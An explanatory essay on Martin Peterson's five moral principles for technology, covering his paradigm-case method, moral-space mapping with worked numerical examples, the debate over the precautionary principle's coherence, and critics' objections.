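# Martin Peterson's five moral principles for technology

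## Why does Peterson use principles made for technology and not one general ethical theory?

The ethics of technology is the branch of applied ethics about the things people make and use. Its questions include whether a government may censor the internet, how much money a country should spend on safer cars, and what a rocket company owes to the villagers beside its launchpad. The philosopher Martin Peterson has tried to develop a method for the field. Peterson earned a doctorate in Stockholm in 2003, held a chair in engineering ethics at Texas A&M University from 2014 to 2026, and moved to Southern Methodist University in Dallas.

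In *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), Peterson defends five moral principles. Very roughly, they concern net benefit (the Cost-Benefit Principle), safeguards against uncertain threats (the Precautionary Principle), the long-term depletion of resources (the Sustainability Principle), people's freedom to govern themselves (the Autonomy Principle) and unfair inequality (the Fairness Principle). The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette notes in a critical review that Peterson does not claim the principles are new (Shrader-Frechette, in *The Ethics of Technology*). Unusually, he does not place them under a general theory of right and wrong, and he determines which principle applies to a problem by comparing it with clear examples.

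A *case* is a situation of moral choice, usually described in 100 to 200 words. One case given to students in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* (Verheyen and Peterson, 2020) describes the roughly 14 million rural Americans without broadband and asks whether it would be morally right to subsidize broadband in North Dakota. A *paradigm case* is so typical of a principle that there is little doubt the principle applies. Peterson's example for the Precautionary Principle is the space shuttle Challenger. The engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned that cold could make a seal leak, but he had no data to prove it. His superiors ignored the warning, and seven astronauts died in January 1986.

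A *prima facie* principle counts for or against an act, but other principles can outweigh it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, but most people would break it to drive an injured stranger to hospital. W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who made the idea famous in 1930, listed seven *prima facie* duties. Peterson's principles are *ultima facie*, which means that when one of them applies, no other can override it. If the Precautionary Principle alone governs the Challenger launch, a manager cannot defend the launch by showing that it passed a cost-benefit test.

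### The argument against starting from a theory

Peterson's argument begins with the purpose of applied ethics. Peterson (2017) writes in *Moralens geometri* (Swedish for "the geometry of morals") that this purpose is to determine which acts we have the strongest moral reasons to believe are right in a concrete situation, given limited and sometimes unreliable information. Normative ethics, by contrast, is the study of what makes right acts right in general.

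Many utilitarians derive applied guidance from their general theory. Their criterion of rightness is whether an act in fact has the best consequences. Since nobody can foresee all the consequences, their method of decision is to choose the act with the best *expected* consequences. They argue that over the long run this does at least as well, on average, as any other rule of choice.

Peterson replies that we do not know which criterion is true, at least not with certainty. He adds that Torbjörn Tännsjö and other utilitarians are wrong if they say otherwise. Even if philosophers found a suitable decision method for every possible criterion, we would still not know which pair of criterion and method to use.

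According to Shea's (2019) review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Peterson also objects that general theories often fail to determine an answer in individual cases. For example, a utilitarian who wants to judge nuclear power needs to know the probability of a meltdown, the harm from waste over centuries, and the harm from whatever fuel would replace it. A follower of Kant, who asks whether everyone could act on the same policy, first has to decide how to describe the policy.

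If vagueness and missing facts count against general theories, they also count against Peterson's principles. Anyone applying the Cost-Benefit Principle needs much the same facts that the utilitarian lacks. Shrader-Frechette points out that several of the other principles depend on words such as "reasonable", "significant" and "unfair", which two people can read in opposite ways. Peterson's argument therefore depends mostly on our not knowing which general theory is true.

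### Could we act on several theories at once?

Not knowing which ethical theory is true is not in itself a reason to stop using theories, just as a doctor who hesitates between two diagnoses does not throw both away. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving each theory a probability of being true, then choosing the act with the highest expected moral value. Peterson objects that this requires comparing amounts of moral value across theories, a problem he says Lockhart also saw.

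Suppose a city council is deciding whether to put cameras on every street. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to utilitarianism, on which the cameras score +10 for preventing crime, and 0.4 to a theory of rights, on which they score −50 for the loss of privacy. Having no cameras scores 0 on both. The expected moral value of the cameras is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14, so the council should refuse them. But if the council divides every score on the rights theory by ten, that theory still ranks the two options the same way, yet the expected value becomes 6 − 2 = 4 and the council should install the cameras. The decision depends on how scores on one theory compare with scores on the other, and there is nothing in either theory that settles this.

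Peterson is quick to conclude that the approach is of no use to people who do applied ethics. Lockhart had already offered a remedy in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), which was to treat the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord went further in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that people can sometimes compare value across theories, and they offer other procedures for cases where people cannot. One adapts a voting rule. On each theory, an option gains a point for every option it beats and loses a point for every option that beats it, and the points are weighted by the theory's probability. In the council's choice, the cameras get 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the alternative gets −0.2, whatever units anyone picks. However, the rule ignores how serious the violation of privacy is, which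 many people would consider the most important thing to know.

This step of Peterson's argument is therefore weaker than it looks. At least one method needs no exchange rate, and the difficulty of comparing theories doesn't by itself show that we must do without them. Peterson still has a practical point, because all these procedures need a list of theories, a probability for each, and a ranking of the options on each, and an engineer with a design to approve is unlikely to have any of these. That is a decent reason to look for something easier to use, but it gives us little reason to think that principles made for technology are closer to the moral truth. Replacing the theories with principles also doesn't remove the uncertainty, since someone can be just as unsure whether the Fairness Principle is correct as whether utilitarianism is.

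### What Peterson borrows, and what he leaves

Peterson builds his alternative from two older approaches. One is casuistry, a way of reasoning about particular cases that has a long history in Catholic moral thought. Peterson calls it "the Catholic method". It rests on Aristotle's idea that we should treat like cases alike. Someone who thinks killing is wrong in one case and right in another should be able to name the morally relevant difference. If two cases differ only slightly, we should treat them only slightly differently. Peterson thinks casuists have reached many badly wrong conclusions, above all the Catholic Church's views on marriage and family planning, but he sees no reason to blame the whole method for them.

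Peterson does not accept the casuists' distrust of principles. Some casuists hold that there are no general principles for evaluating or comparing cases, and Shea quotes Peterson's answer that applied ethics needs "sharp and precise moral principles". A casuist might ask what a principle adds if we can already judge a case by its likeness to a clear one. The best answer is probably that two cases can raise the same kind of question and still deserve opposite verdicts. If the managers of another shuttle launch had the same unproven warning but waited for warmer weather, their case would closely resemble Challenger. The Precautionary Principle would apply to both cases, but these managers would have followed it.

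Peterson's principles follow a model from medicine. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good) and justice. These are "mid-level" principles, more specific than an ethical theory and more general than a verdict on one patient. They hold prima facie, meaning that one can be outweighed by another, so a doctor works out which of them apply to a case and weighs them against each other.

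Peterson rejects the idea of weighing moral principles against each other. Words like "weight" and "balance" suggest physical objects acted on by forces, and he thinks it is hard to explain what they mean in moral philosophy. He writes that such talk easily turns into *snömos*, a Swedish word for slush that also means empty talk. He therefore proposes ultima facie principles. Ideally, just one of them settles a case, and the rest get no weight at all.

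Critics doubt that Peterson has eliminated the weighing. Shea finds that it recurs in the book under other names, for instance in disagreements about which paradigm case is most similar to the case at hand. Verheyen and Peterson concede much of this. They say that their account does not capture the balancing itself, and that people's judgments of similarity "describe the situation after the balancing process." On that description, a person still balances while deciding how alike two cases are.

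This is an improvement in one way, because judgments of similarity can be compared, and a person who calls two cases alike but treats them differently has to explain why. But Shrader-Frechette also sees a loss. She asks how people can debate and correct their principles if every principle is final from the start. With prima facie principles, two people who disagree can at least say which consideration each thinks the other has underrated.

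### Where the principles get their authority

*Specific Features of Medical Ethics*, an overview of Beauchamp and Childress's approach, describes their four principles as justified partly "from above", by ethical theory. Peterson has given up that support, so the reason to follow his five principles has to come from below, from cases.

Lokhorst (2018), in the review *Martin Peterson*, quotes the procedure from the book. Peterson starts with cases in which there is little or no doubt "about what ought to be done and why" and finds the principle that best accounts for the judgment in each. He then extends the principles to less clear cases by comparing how similar the cases are. According to Shea, Peterson also chooses between rival versions of a principle by how well they explain our considered intuition about the paradigm case. Aristotle's rule about like cases can extend a judgment from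 one case to the next, but the first judgment has to come from intuition.

This approach has some merit, because a utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about the foundations of ethics can still agree that the managers should have listened to Boisjoly. An argument that starts from that judgment has a better chance of persuading both.

The words "and why" are the problem, because the utilitarian and the Kantian agree about what the managers should have done but not about the reason. The utilitarian will point to the expected deaths, and the Kantian to what the managers owed the crew. Peterson needs them to accept the Precautionary Principle as a common explanation that stops short of the deeper one. Perhaps they would, but a utilitarian could fairly say that the principle is just a useful summary of the real reason, and that a single theory best explains all the clear cases taken together.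 Verheyen and Peterson argue against this with survey results that they think no single principle can explain, though those results concern what people believe, not which beliefs are correct.

Peterson claims that the five principles are "necessary and jointly sufficient" for analyzing ethical issues about technology. Lokhorst finds no proof of this in the book. Why are there five principles, when four or six would divide up the cases just as well, and why is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, not among them? The claim is also hard to reconcile with a remark that Verheyen and Peterson quote from the book, that the list could be revised if new cases turned up which the five principles could not plausibly handle. The remark is easier to defend than the claim, because principles drawn from clear cases are only as good as the cases someone thought to include,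 and this method can show little more than that the principles have been sufficient so far.

### Where does technology end?

Principles made for one domain need a limit on where they apply. Peterson's definition, as Shea quotes it, covers what is right "when we develop, use, or modify technological artifacts". This definition is broad, since pills and hospital ventilators are both artifacts.

Verheyen and Peterson name the development of new drugs as a borderline case that seems to belong to both technology and medicine. Its classification determines which principles apply. Suppose a company has a promising drug and weak evidence that it damages the liver. Under the four medical principles, the company would weigh the benefit to many patients against the possible harm. If drug development counts as technology and the case resembles Challenger closely enough, the Precautionary Principle alone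 applies, and the benefit to patients matters only so far as it affects which precautions are reasonable.

Peterson's principles also differ from biomedical ethics in their treatment of consent. Shrader-Frechette calls consent the cornerstone of biomedical ethics and complains that Peterson says nothing about informed consent. She doubts that his Autonomy Principle covers it, because he values autonomy only as a means to other things. Yet her review also shows Peterson discussing the hazards of drugs in connection with precaution, so in practice he does not leave those hazards to biomedical ethics.

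Verheyen and Peterson suggest that future research might fit medicine and technology into one larger scheme, but they leave open whether this can be done. Such a scheme would solve the drug company's problem, but it would also make the principles less specific to technology. Merging more domains in this way would eventually produce a list of principles for all conduct, like the one Ross published in 1930.

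## What does each principle require, and which case anchors it?

Under each of the five principles, a technological intervention is morally right *only if* it meets a certain condition. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In most countries, for example, you may drive only if you have a licence, but having one doesn't make it legal to drive drunk. An intervention that fails a principle is therefore wrong, but one that passes could still be wrong for some other reason.

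Peterson wants to reach verdicts of "right" as well as "wrong". Suppose the Precautionary Principle alone governs a rocket launch and the managers take every reasonable precaution. The launch is right only if nothing outside the principle could make it wrong. To show that, Peterson has to rely on his claim that the five principles are jointly sufficient, for which Lokhorst found no proof.

Each principle is also meant to cover only the interventions it applies to. Peterson included this restriction in his 2018 restatement of the principles, but the definitions that Verheyen and Peterson gave students leave it out. Without it, the principles are too strict. For example, the Autonomy Principle would forbid a speed camera, however many lives it saved, because it slightly reduces drivers' freedom.

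### The Cost-Benefit Principle

Under the Cost-Benefit Principle, an intervention is right only if its surplus of benefits over costs, counting everyone it affects, is "greater than that of every alternative".

Shea notes that the book's paradigm case is a choice among car safety improvements, and the 2020 study uses it again. American regulators in the mid-1990s had a limited budget and a list of options. Bonding windshields with adhesive cost nothing, crash-dummy tests cost $63,000, collapsible steering columns $67,000, front disk brakes $240,000, and a dual master cylinder for the brakes $450,000. Each would prevent one statistical death a year, meaning one fewer death on average, although nobody could say whose. The four cheapest improvements would together prevent four deaths a year for $370,000, which is $80,000 less than the brake cylinder would cost to prevent one.

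Buying the cheap ones first is hard to dispute. But the case text also describes these figures as costs per *life-year* saved. If preventing a death saves 40 years of life, the cylinder costs $18 million per death prevented, not $450,000. The order of the list stays the same as long as every prevented death saves the same number of years, but the choice of unit can determine whether the cylinder is worth buying at all. A regulator who values a prevented death at $10 million would buy it at $450,000 per death but not at $18 million.

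The example is also easier than most uses of the principle because every improvement has the same benefit, so nobody has to put a price on a life to rank them. Verheyen and Peterson's second case depends on prices. American agencies had estimated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $21, while serious cuts would pay for themselves only if the damage came to between $36 and $88. At $21, a cut that costs $36 a ton loses $15, so the principle rules it out. At $88, the same cut gains $52, so the moral verdict depends on how officials estimate the damage.

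Under the "greater than" wording, if two adhesives tie for the largest surplus, using either would be wrong, because neither surplus is greater than the other. Peterson's 2018 wording is clearly better. It requires a surplus "at least as large" as that of every alternative, so the engineer may choose either adhesive.

A more familiar objection is that adding up benefits can justify violating someone's rights. Peterson could assign a negative number to each violation, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh it. According to Shea, Peterson prefers filters. An *output filter* removes options from the possible actions. Suppose a factory produces a surplus of 100 if it secretly dumps waste beside a village, 60 if it treats the waste, and 40 if it closes down. The filter removes dumping, so the factory should treat its waste. If Peterson instead subtracted 30 for the violation, dumping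 would still score higher, at 70 to 60. An *input filter* changes the description of the case before anyone adds up the benefits, for example by leaving out the pleasure a voyeur gets from flying a drone past his neighbours' windows.

Peterson concludes that many people who reject consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter, can accept the principle in this form. Shrader-Frechette, otherwise a severe critic of the book, finds its discussion of filters useful. But someone still has to decide which rights deserve a filter, which is partly why Shea thinks Peterson's approach still requires the weighing he wanted to avoid.

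### The Precautionary Principle

The Precautionary Principle requires that "reasonable precautionary measures are taken to safeguard against non-negligible but uncertain threats". In the Challenger case, Boisjoly warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo about six months before the launch, and he repeated the warning the night before it. The 2020 study adds the case of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. Researchers showed in the 1990s that it causes cancer in animals, but they disagreed about whether it does so in humans. The question is whether it would have been right to ban it then.

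Both descriptions also include the outcome. The shuttle exploded, and a 2011 US government report concluded that the solvent could be "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen". Precaution looks best when the threat turns out to be real. Neither case shows how much people should give up when a warning might be false, which is usually the hard part to decide.

Peterson did not always accept precaution as a guide to action. In 2006 he published a proof that precautionary decision rules are incoherent. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007), written for biologists, opens with a London drug trial that had put six healthy volunteers in intensive care.

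*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) explains the more powerful of the proof's two versions. It starts from a minimal precautionary rule. Roughly, if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, we should prefer the other act. Peterson adds a condition about trade-offs, which he calls Archimedean. If we make a worse non-fatal outcome more likely and a better one less likely, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

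Boyer-Kassem's numbers for this trade-off can be applied to two pesticides. The first has four equally likely results, worth +10, +5, −5 and −10, and only the last is fatal. The second has the same four results with chances of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%, so it is less likely to produce the best harvest but also less likely to kill anyone. Both have an expected value of zero, so someone who accepts the trade-off could rate them equal. But the second is ten percentage points less likely to be fatal, so the precautionary rule makes it strictly better, which contradicts rating them equal. The full theorem also assumes that preferences form a consistent ranking and that we never prefer an act whose rival turns out at least as well whatever happens.

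Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson introduced the trade-off condition for this proof, and that people who believe in precaution have little reason to accept it, since they hold that ordinary benefits cannot make up for a catastrophe. This seems right. A rule that first minimises the chance of a fatal outcome, and considers other benefits only to break ties, doesn't contradict itself. It is very hard to live by, though, because it would require a country to give up almost anything for a slightly lower risk of disaster. Peterson proved that strict precaution conflicts with ordinary trade-offs, which isn't enough to call it incoherent.

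Boyer-Kassem also objects that the proof assumes people can list the possible outcomes, although they often invoke precaution when they can't. Damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, for instance, came as a surprise. Peterson replied, but Boyer-Kassem stood by the objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the proof still works when people cannot compare every pair of outcomes, which had been part of the dispute. Stewart's version of Peterson's simpler theorem needs just two conditions. The first is a precautionary rule, including the clause that if two acts are equally likely to end in catastrophe, neither is ruled out. The second is that, other things being equal, an act is better if a bad outcome is less likely. If two pesticides each have a 1% chance of killing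 someone, but one is more likely to give a good harvest, both are acceptable under the first condition, while only the one more likely to give a good harvest is acceptable under the second.

This conflict is easy to avoid because, as Stewart admits, a defender of precaution might reject the clause about ties. Stewart's stronger theorem doesn't include that clause. It still relies on a weaker version of the trade-off condition, so someone who refuses all such trades can presumably resist the conclusion.

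The proof mostly doesn't apply to the principle in the 2017 book, which sets a condition for acting at all. Shea compares Peterson's treatment of it to the filters because it removes reckless options without ranking the rest. The word "reasonable" also allows benefits and costs to be considered, so the less deadly act is not necessarily better.

Besides this version about action, the book has three about belief. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, names the ideas behind them. One is a preference for false positives, meaning it is better to wrongly believe something is dangerous than to miss a real danger. Another is non-monotonicity, which Elkin explains only as "more is not always better". The third is the *ecumenical principle*, under which decision makers should consider every expert's view, not just the most prominent. None of these ranks actions, so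 the 2006 proof doesn't affect them.

Elkin objects that Peterson's ecumenical principle lets a decision maker believe whatever at least some experts believe. If one doctor thinks a drug works and another thinks it doesn't, an official can side with either and disregard the other, which the principle should prevent. In the same way, the Challenger's managers could have ignored Boisjoly if they had found a single engineer confident in the seal. Elkin would have the official keep the experts' different probabilities, say 0.3 and 0.9, rather than average them to 0.6. This represents the disagreement more accurately, but the managers would still have to decide whether to launch.

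Peterson also considers maximin but rejects it, because reasonable people would risk a small loss for a large enough gain even if they knew nothing about the probabilities. Shrader-Frechette replies that this refutes only a caricature of John Rawls, the political philosopher whom Peterson credits with popularizing maximin. Rawls reserved the rule for large-scale social choices with potentially catastrophic outcomes and no reliable probabilities. The Challenger launch was not a choice for a whole society, but it had the other two features, and maximin gives the right answer there because the worst result of waiting is a delay. Peterson therefore needs a better reason for rejecting maximin.

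### The Sustainability Principle

An intervention satisfies the Sustainability Principle only if it avoids "any significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources". The book's paradigm case is whether it is wrong not to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Only 41% of the philosophers Peterson surveyed applied the principle to this case, which makes it an odd choice. Shrader-Frechette complains that the description of the case leaves out who caused the problem and who will suffer from it. Rich countries produced most of the emissions and poor countries will bear most of the harm, so a fuller description might have made this a case about fairness.

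The 2020 study instead uses a reservoir at Ten Mile Creek in Florida and a plan to replace nearly a third of gasoline with biofuels. It uses climate change, in the form of a carbon price, as the case for the Cost-Benefit Principle. The same problem can apparently anchor either principle, depending on whether it is described in dollars. The two new cases also don't test the prohibition on depletion very well. A reservoir that protects Florida's water passes easily, but because the condition is only necessary, passing it is not a reason to build the reservoir.

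Peterson argues that natural resources have only *instrumental value*, meaning they matter only as a means to something else, such as human welfare. The best-known challenge to this view is the Last Man, a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan). In The Ethics Centre's version, *thought experiment the last man on earth*, the last person alive kills painlessly, so no animal suffers, and no human is left to miss what is gone. If the act is still wrong, it seems nature must matter for its own sake. The Prindle Institute uses the example to suggest that most people's intuitions lean that way.

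Peterson answers with a different Last Man case, in which the man detonates a nuclear weapon in empty space simply because he wants to. The explosion destroys nothing of value, yet Peterson thinks that any moral theorist who cares about motives would call it wrong. If so, the wrong in Routley's case could also lie in the motive rather than in the value of nature. Shea doubts that moral theorists would agree, and many people would probably call the explosion pointless but not wrong. Even if Peterson is right, destroying a living planet seems much worse than destroying nothing from the same motive, and he would have to explain why.

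His view also makes it less clear why sustainability needs its own principle. A cost-benefit analysis that covers enough years would already count the harm that depletion does to people. The Sustainability Principle goes further and forbids significant depletion even when the gains outweigh the loss. That is harder to justify if a forest matters only for what it does for people, since the trade would leave them better off.

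### The Autonomy Principle

The Autonomy Principle says that an intervention must not reduce the "independence, self-governance or freedom" of the people it affects. Its paradigm case in both the book and the 2020 study is China's Great Firewall, a censorship project that began in 1998 and blocks information the authorities consider politically dissident.

The study pairs the autonomy principle with the city of Denton, Texas, which effectively banned fracking in November 2014. A few months later, the state legislature took away cities' power to regulate fracking. In the case description, property owners feel that this restricted their "independence, self-governance and freedom". The phrase repeats the principle's definition almost word for word, so a student could match the case to the principle just by spotting it. The case also shows how hard the principle is to satisfy. Denton's ban reduced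 the freedom of anyone who wanted to drill, and the state's law reduced the self-governance of residents who wanted the ban, so the principle makes both wrong if both count as technological interventions.

Peterson thinks that autonomy, too, has only instrumental value, "just like money and other financial assets". Shrader-Frechette objects that consent to a technology is quite unlike money because it often protects people's right to life. She finds that only one of the book's fifteen case descriptions mentions anything like a lack of consent to a health-threatening technology.

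A plant might release a small amount of a carcinogen without telling its neighbours. If lost autonomy could be compensated like lost money, the company could make up for it by widening the neighbours' choices in some other way, perhaps with free internet access. Most of them would probably still feel that the company had wronged them by not asking. Peterson could reply that keeping people uninformed reduces their self-governance, so his wording already covers consent. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on reading into the principle something the book never discusses.

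### The Fairness Principle

The Fairness Principle rules out interventions that lead to "unfair inequalities among the people affected by it". Peterson calculates where a paradigm case for this principle would lie by averaging the positions of several cases about fairness, rather than starting with an existing one.

Two cases come from the 2020 study. The first is a proposal to subsidize broadband in North Dakota, where the sparse population makes private networks expensive. The second is a launchpad that SpaceX announced in 2014 for a beach near Brownsville, Texas. Local bodies offered the company more than $20 million in incentives. The city's residents could expect a return on that money, but the villagers of Boca Chica, two miles from the pad, faced evacuations and possible damage to their homes. The moral question is whether SpaceX may leave the villagers without compensation.

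Peterson distinguishes four notions of fairness, which can lead to different conclusions: equal opportunities, desert, legitimate transactions and strict equality. It is unfair that people in North Dakota cannot take online classes or apply for distant jobs if fairness means equal opportunities, but not if it means legitimate transactions, since companies only declined to sell them something at a loss. The villagers of Boca Chica can complain of unfairness under either desert or legitimate transactions, because they did nothing to deserve the damage and never agreed to it.

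According to Shea, Peterson lets the relevant meaning of "fair" depend on where a case lies in moral space, the map on which morally similar cases lie close together. This fits the way people talk, since a fair exam and a fair price are fair in different ways. But it risks being circular, because placing the broadband case on the map requires judging how similar it is to other cases, and it is hard to see how to do that without already having some idea of what is unfair about it.

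### How much do the words decide?

Shrader-Frechette calls terms like "reasonable" and "unfair" weasel words. For example, in the Challenger case, Boisjoly's superiors could have accepted the Precautionary Principle and still launched, by saying that delaying a shuttle over a warning without data is not a reasonable measure. To show that they broke the principle, we would first have to show that they were unreasonable, which is the point in dispute.

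Peterson can reply that the paradigm cases give these words their meaning. Since he picks the reading of a principle that best fits its paradigm case, "reasonable" must refer to something the managers failed to do. This helps with launches very similar to Challenger's, but it doesn't tell anyone how long to delay a launch or how much to spend on checking a seal. Verheyen and Peterson expect that the Cost-Benefit Principle would probably apply as well if the description included the cost of postponing the launch. The case is clear partly because it omits this cost, which would make "reasonable" hard to judge.

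## How does a paradigm case decide which principle applies?

Under Peterson's rule, if a case is a paradigm case for a principle, that principle applies to it. Any other case comes under the principle whose paradigm case is morally most similar to it. The rule extends Aristotle's idea that we should treat like cases alike, since two cases that both resemble the Challenger case more than any other paradigm come under the same principle.

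Peterson treats each case as a point in moral space and represents similarity as distance. He gets the distances by asking people to rate pairs of cases from 0 (fully alike) to 7 (no moral similarity), though critics complain that he never says in what respect the cases should be compared. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling then positions the cases to fit the ratings as closely as possible. The fit is rarely perfect, and Peterson compares the result to a flat map of the Earth, on which Sweden and Canada look too big.

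The rule doesn't strictly require the map. Someone who has rated a new case against every paradigm case can pick the one with the lowest number, which avoids the distortion. Peterson needs the map to draw borders between the principles and to calculate average positions.

The idea comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory of *conceptual spaces* represents concepts as regions in a space. The usual construction, which *Cheaper Spaces* illustrates with colour, starts from a space in which distance represents how different two shades look. Researchers find the most typical red, the most typical orange and so on, and then assign every other shade to the nearest of these. The result is a *Voronoi tessellation*, a division of the space into regions around chosen "seed" points, where each region holds all the points closer to its own seed than to any other. The border between two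 neighbouring regions runs halfway between their seeds. In Peterson's theory, the seeds are the paradigm cases, and each principle applies throughout the region around its paradigm case.

Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces describes how people sort things. Peterson, as Shrader-Frechette quotes him, wants to say how moral principles should be construed, not how people form them. So even if the theory explained colour words perfectly, Peterson would need a further argument to show that we should apply the principle whose paradigm case is nearest. For this he relies on Aristotle's rule that like cases should be treated alike.

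### A worked example

Suppose a town wants to heat its schools with hydrogen. An engineer worries that the old pipes could leak but has no data to prove it, so the case is a little like Challenger. It is also a little like choosing among car safety improvements, because the town must compare several heating systems on a fixed budget.

In this example, the precautionary paradigm is at (0, 0), the cost-benefit paradigm is at (4, 0) and the schools are at (1.5, 1). By Pythagoras's theorem, the schools are √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.8 from the precautionary paradigm and √(2.5² + 1²) ≈ 2.7 from the cost-benefit one. Because the schools are closer to the precautionary paradigm, only the Precautionary Principle applies. The town must take reasonable measures against leaks, and the larger surplus another system would bring gets no weight of its own.

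The border between the two principles is the vertical line where the first coordinate is 2. If the schools were at (1.9, 1), only the Precautionary Principle would still apply, and at (2.1, 1), only the Cost-Benefit Principle would. This fits badly with Peterson's own version of Aristotle's rule, that fairly similar cases should be treated fairly similarly. The jump matters only when the principles recommend different acts, because a tiny difference in how someone judges similarity can then reverse the verdict.

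### Where do the paradigm cases come from?

Peterson gives two ways to identify a paradigm case. The *ex ante* method is to choose a case before drawing the map, because there is a direct reason to think it typical. Near-unanimous agreement that the Precautionary Principle applies to Challenger would be such a reason. The *ex post* method is to average the positions of several cases that a principle clearly covers. If the Cost-Benefit Principle clearly covers cases at (3, 1) and (5, −1), its paradigm lies at (4, 0), even if nobody has described a case there.

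An ex post paradigm can move whenever someone adds a clear case. Suppose someone adds two more cost-benefit cases, at (2.5, 3) and (2.5, 1). The average of all four is then (3.25, 1), which is 1.75 from the schools. The precautionary paradigm is still about 1.80 away, so the Cost-Benefit Principle now applies to the town's choice, although nothing about the pipes or the budget has changed.

Peterson accepts that paradigms can shift as people apply a principle to new cases, much as a court's reading of a law shifts. But it is odd to call a principle final when its scope depends on which examples someone happened to collect. An ex ante paradigm, chosen in advance, does not shift, but it relies heavily on one intuition.

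Lokhorst points out that the book gives two conflicting descriptions of its procedure on the same page. The first starts with "nonparadigmatic" cases about which we feel reasonably certain, then locates the paradigm cases by averaging. The second starts with the paradigm cases. Lokhorst would reconcile them by changing "nonparadigmatic" to "paradigmatic" in the first, but then we would need paradigm cases to find the paradigm cases.

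More likely, the first passage describes the ex post method and the second describes something closer to the ex ante method. Shea's summary supports this reading, because in it the ex post method also starts from non-paradigm cases. If so, the passages don't contradict each other, but readers still need to know which method Peterson is using, since the two methods can put the same paradigm in different places.

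### What if two principles apply?

A principle can have more than one paradigm case. According to Shea, this can happen because the principle has more than one interpretation, or because we are unsure where an ex post paradigm lies. Suppose the Cost-Benefit Principle has its original paradigm at (4, 0) and a second one at (2, 2). The second paradigm is √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.1 from the schools, closer than either of the other paradigms.

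Peterson concludes that both principles apply to the schools, even though the nearest paradigm is now the one for the Cost-Benefit Principle. He treats all the paradigm cases for a principle as equally important, so in effect he draws the map twice. The schools fall under the Precautionary Principle when the cost-benefit paradigm is at (4, 0), and under the Cost-Benefit Principle when it is at (2, 2). They therefore lie where the two principles' regions overlap.

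This makes the border less abrupt by adding a zone between pure precaution and pure cost-benefit. But the zone itself has sharp edges, and it isn't obvious why a distant paradigm case should still count when a closer one is available.

Peterson says that two conclusive moral considerations oppose each other in such a zone, and that rightness therefore comes in degrees. He doesn't weigh the principles against each other. He treats a case exactly on a border the same way.

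Suppose installing the hydrogen system at once would give the town the largest surplus, but testing the pipes first is the only reasonable precaution. Installing at once satisfies the Cost-Benefit Principle and violates the Precautionary Principle, and testing first does the reverse. On Peterson's view, each act is somewhat right and somewhat wrong. If testing first also gave the largest surplus, it would satisfy both principles and they would not conflict.

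Shrader-Frechette quotes the book as saying that the agent is "free to randomize" among such acts provided that each conflicting principle "gets its due", so the town could toss a coin. A coin toss favours neither principle, but few parents would accept it as the reason their children's school has untested pipes. And if a principle's due is a share of the probability, someone has to choose between 50:50 and 90:10, and that choice looks a lot like weighing the principles.

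### Nuclear power

Peterson's main real-world example is nuclear power. He and Hillerbrand had already defended a gradualist view of it in a paper he lists as *Nuclear power is neither right nor wrong* (2014). A reactor carries a small risk of a terrible accident, which is a reason for precaution. Closing it may mean burning more coal, which is bad for sustainability and probably for people's health. If both principles apply, keeping the reactor and closing it are each partly right, which suits a debate in which both sides have a serious point.

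The book's case is about whether it is right for Germany to phase out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. According to Shrader-Frechette, the case description mentions the triple meltdown, nuclear power's 22% share of German electricity before the accident, and the government's plan to close every reactor by 2022. (The last three closed in April 2023.) Most of the people Peterson surveyed chose the Precautionary Principle.

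She objects that the description leaves out the facts that would make other principles relevant. For instance, the law in Europe caps the industry's liability for an accident at €1.5 billion, which she puts at less than 1% of the losses from Chernobyl. Citizens would bear nearly all the rest, which raises a question of fairness. She also mentions government subsidies, which are relevant to costs and benefits, and public opposition, which is relevant to autonomy.

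All her additions count against nuclear power, and someone else could add the coal that Germany would burn instead. But she is right that the description largely determines whether a case falls under one principle or several. A writer can make a hard case easy by leaving out details. The gradualist verdict also gives a government little guidance unless it identifies which option is *more* right.

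### From technology to ethics in general

Peterson extends the idea well beyond technology in *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023). He defends the *gradualist hypothesis* that our moral language includes, and should include, terms like "somewhat right", and that these terms accurately describe some acts. Calling murder more wrong than speeding is a different claim, since both can be entirely wrong. A gradualist verdict also need not involve vagueness, as when nobody can say exactly how late at night a noisy party becomes wrong. Peterson hopes such verdicts could calm disputes over abortion, capital punishment and nuclear power.

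Peterson illustrates degrees of rightness with an example from his earlier work on consequentialism. Act A gives Alice 99 units of wellbeing and Bob 1. Act B gives Alice 50 and Bob 49, and act C gives both of them nothing. A has the highest total and C is perfectly equal, while B comes very close to the best in both respects. Peterson suggests that, on a scale from 0 to 1, B might be right to degree 0.99 and A and C to degree 0.5.

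This is more useful than a coin toss, because an agent can choose the act that is most right. But it is hard to believe that C is exactly as right as A when both Alice and Bob would be better off under A. And to arrive at 0.99, someone has to decide how much a slightly lower total and a slight inequality matter together, which seems to be weighing again.

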